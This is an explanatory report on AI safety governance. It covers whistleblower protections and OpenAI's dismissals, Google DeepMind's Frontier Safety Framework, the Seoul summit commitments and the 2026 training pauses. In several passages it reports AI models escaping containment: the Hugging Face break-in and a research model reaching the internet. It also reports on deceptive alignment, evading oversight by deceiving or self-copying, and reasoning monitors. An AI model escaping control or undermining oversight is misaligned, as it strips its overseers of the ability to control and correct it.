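On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, and six people signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity;
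- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signers argued they needed it because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

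Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the public allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer noted that the signers might have said so little because their agreements still forbade them to say more. Readers therefore could not tell whether the signers knew of something worse.

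In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to the authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations. The rule covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement as well as enforcement itself, so the fact that OpenAI never acted on its threats would be no defence. The company said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

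### Whistleblower law in 2026

American law still protects AI workers who raise concerns only in some circumstances. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protection, use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw that the model might escape its test environment and warned a government body. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only when government employees make them. Protections for employees of private companies mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

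California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some warnings about safety, but only when the danger is catastrophic. The law defines that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

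Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and their employers could not force them into arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also cover contractors. Congress had enacted neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

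Probably none of this would have covered Kokotajlo, who had no specific danger to report to an official and wanted to tell the public that he no longer trusted the company.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

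### The dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its rules on sensitive information by three researchers it had fired (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees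 for raising concerns." Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

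On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about the company's Astra model to The Information, and urged OpenAI to keep admitting outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

Much of the dispute is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share materials with outsiders, but neither side has published enough to show whether what remained in them was confidential. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing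 messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. People who leak secrets use that setting, as do many people who simply value their privacy.

The case differs from those of 2024 in that the three criticised OpenAI in a public letter, under their own names, within about a week of losing their jobs. Under the old exit papers, they could have lost their equity for writing it. However, they warned that the dismissals had frightened their remaining colleagues. Current employees can still lose their jobs, whatever the terms of the exit papers.

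*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

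## What was promised around the Seoul summit, and was it kept?

On 21 May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI gave up its exit terms, it and fifteen other companies promised the British and South Korean governments not to build or release a model whose risks they could not control. They also promised to publish safety policies, and most did, though the quality was uneven. The first promise was not seriously tested until 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its own version of it and OpenAI twice paused training.

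### How Google DeepMind's framework worked

A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. People can support one without agreeing on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because a company that doesn't expect it for decades gives up little by promising to act if it does. The idea dates from 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the nonprofit METR. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind came third on 17 May 2024.

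Google DeepMind (2024) traced the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identified the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It called these minimums critical capability levels and began with seven.

| Area | What a model at the critical level could do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources by itself and run copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
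| Biosecurity | Significantly help an expert develop a new one |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning research | Greatly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning research | Fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

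Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the models of the day could not yet pose these risks. The tests, which DeepMind called early warning evaluations, therefore had to give notice before a model could. Passing one is a bad sign, because it means the model did well at dangerous tasks.

DeepMind aimed to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had risen sixfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses twice as much computing power and finds a method that needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold (2 × 3).

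Suppose DeepMind tests a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute. The next tests fall at 6 units and at 36. The test at 6 units has to trigger a warning if a model could reach a critical level anywhere before 36, because DeepMind might not test again until then. This only works if capabilities grow fairly smoothly. The test at 6 units might miss a skill that appeared suddenly at 20.

The second trigger for new tests was every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a model after the main run. Fine-tuning can make a model noticeably more capable while adding little compute. This trigger was probably the more important one. At the growth that the interim scientific report projected (120-fold to 2,000-fold by late 2026), the sixfold rule would have required only two to four new rounds of tests in about three years.

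If a model set off the alarm, DeepMind would draw up a plan using two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters it runs on, because anyone who steals them can remove its safety training. DeepMind described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally can't access the weights. Deployment measures limit what users can get the model to do. These had four levels, and DeepMind admitted that reaching the highest was "an open research problem". If the alarm went off before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests.

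### What it left open, and what later versions changed

Critics objected that the document committed DeepMind to very little. DeepMind said only that it aimed to meet the testing intervals. It listed levels of danger and levels of protection but did not say which protection went with which danger, so readers could not tell how securely it would guard a model that helped amateurs make a biological weapon. It did not commit to publishing test results, and it was still "exploring" whom to alert when a model triggered a warning. It left AI systems that act against people to a future version.

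DeepMind could fairly reply that the science was young and that precise rules built on poor tests might be wrong. It had called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reports that the company used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0. But this is a defense of the framework as a research plan, which gives outsiders little to hold a company to.

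Version 2.0, of 4 February 2025, filled the largest gap. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each critical capability level. Before general release, a company body had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. Version 2.0 was also the first to cover deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The first remedy was to monitor a model's written reasoning automatically.

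Other parts became looser. DeepMind replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with a statement that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also dropped the critical level for autonomy. In 2024 it had written that it "would" put work on hold or add protocols, but its response plan now "may involve" a hold.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described version 3.0 of the framework, dated 22 September 2025, which added a critical level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The new version also extended safety cases to large-scale use inside Google of models that are very good at AI research. This was sensible, because a company might use such a model heavily for months before anyone outside sees it.

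Version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Google also raised the security it recommends for models that could be dangerously misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It now reviews the framework at least once a year.

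The most debatable part of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that Google may consider what other companies' public models can already do when it decides whether a release is acceptably safe. If a similar model with weak safeguards is already available, one more adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for all. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that some of its safeguards would protect society only if the whole industry adopted them.

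*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the update a meaningful improvement but said the new governance section lacked detail. Google had not explained who could block a release or what would happen if its teams disagreed.

Google has gone further than the 2024 text required. On 30 September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assessed the model against both kinds of threshold and included tests by independent outsiders. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though parts of that work were becoming automated.

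### The promise of the sixteen companies

The companies that signed at Seoul were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They came from North America, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, which became China's best-known AI developer that winter, did not join.

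The text, UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how they will stay below them.
- Companies are accountable. They assign roles and give enough resources to the work.
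- Companies are open about how they carry this out, except where disclosure would itself increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The strictest commitment, under the first outcome, was that "in the extreme" the companies would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

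Each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and decided whether a model had crossed them. The signatories agreed that thresholds should be specific enough for a breach to be assessed. They could change their approach if they announced the change and gave reasons. Bengio, who chaired the interim scientific report, welcomed the pledge but told Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

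### What the governments agreed

Governments signed three texts, which are easy to confuse. The Australian government reprinted them in full (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024)).

On 21 May leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and, annexed to it, a Statement of Intent on AI safety science. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group did not include China, India or any country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The Declaration was mostly about principles, among them that safety, innovation and inclusivity belong together. The Statement of Intent had a more practical aim, an international network of bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which might share information about models and build tests together.

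Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, a much wider group that included India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that China took part in the discussions but did not sign. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley, and the Chinese company Zhipu had made commitments of its own at Seoul.

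The ministers gave two examples of how an AI model's capabilities could pose severe risks: it could help people outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own statement was more cautious, as they planned to identify thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

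The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its closing statement. Companies still set their own thresholds. The network of institutes did form, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

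### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, took the deadline to be 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divided the same sixteen into six companies that complied fully, four that complied in part and six that fell short.

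METR asked a simpler question, whether a company had published a framework for severe risks at all. By that measure METR (2025) already counted twelve in March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. The number had not changed by December, when xAI's was no longer labelled a draft. Combining that count with the list of laggards in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives this picture:

| | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
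|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Ten of the sixteen companies published a safety framework, nine of them in full by about the deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs before the summit, so the voluntary promise made in Seoul may have led the other seven to write one.

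The contents are less impressive. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul text requires both, but only six frameworks had them: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had neither. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve in detail, with a median of about 18%, and calculated that a company copying the best practice of each of its peers would get 54%. The paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them, much like OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute.

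### From promise to law

Companies at Seoul volunteered to obey rules that they wrote themselves, so a sceptic could conclude that the summit achieved little. The best counterargument is that lawmakers later passed laws covering the kind of document that sets out those rules.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

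The Seoul summit turned the practice of three companies into something governments could describe as normal for the industry. The idea already existed, though, and nobody can show that these rules depended on the summit. In both places, the company still sets the thresholds. A legal duty to follow its own policy can also tempt a company to promise less. According to the review of Google's version 3.1, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for meeting their legal obligations. Their broader voluntary promises may therefore be easier to change than the ones a regulator can enforce.

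### The pledge to halt in 2026

Anthropic was one of the six companies that set conditions for halting both development and deployment. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

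There is a serious case for such a change, because if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most advanced models will soon come from less careful companies and the world may be no safer. But this was equally true in May 2024, and the signatories made no exception for it. They allowed their approaches to "evolve", but that word most naturally covers how a company keeps risks below its thresholds, not whether it stops when it can't. Anthropic's decision is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the Seoul pledge, though it isn't evidence that the company has gone ahead with a model it judged too dangerous. Unlike Google, Anthropic has also taken on a new duty to publish reports on the overall risk of its models.

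OpenAI came closer to the situation the pledge describes. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down: its own models' attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), in Time, reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. Axios reported that it was a two-week pause and affected only some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

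By 11 September OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. The framework allows a launch if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. Still, a warning about a capability had contributed to a slowdown before release, which is how frameworks are supposed to work.

The second pause came after a research model escaped containment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November it was training frontier models without live internet access and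 could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. But they were short, and OpenAI alone decided when they began and ended. No company has faced the much harder test of halting for a year while rivals catch up. Altman seems to have had this difficulty in mind between the two pauses, when he talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The companies at Seoul had each promised to stop at a threshold they set themselves, with no arrangement for stopping together.
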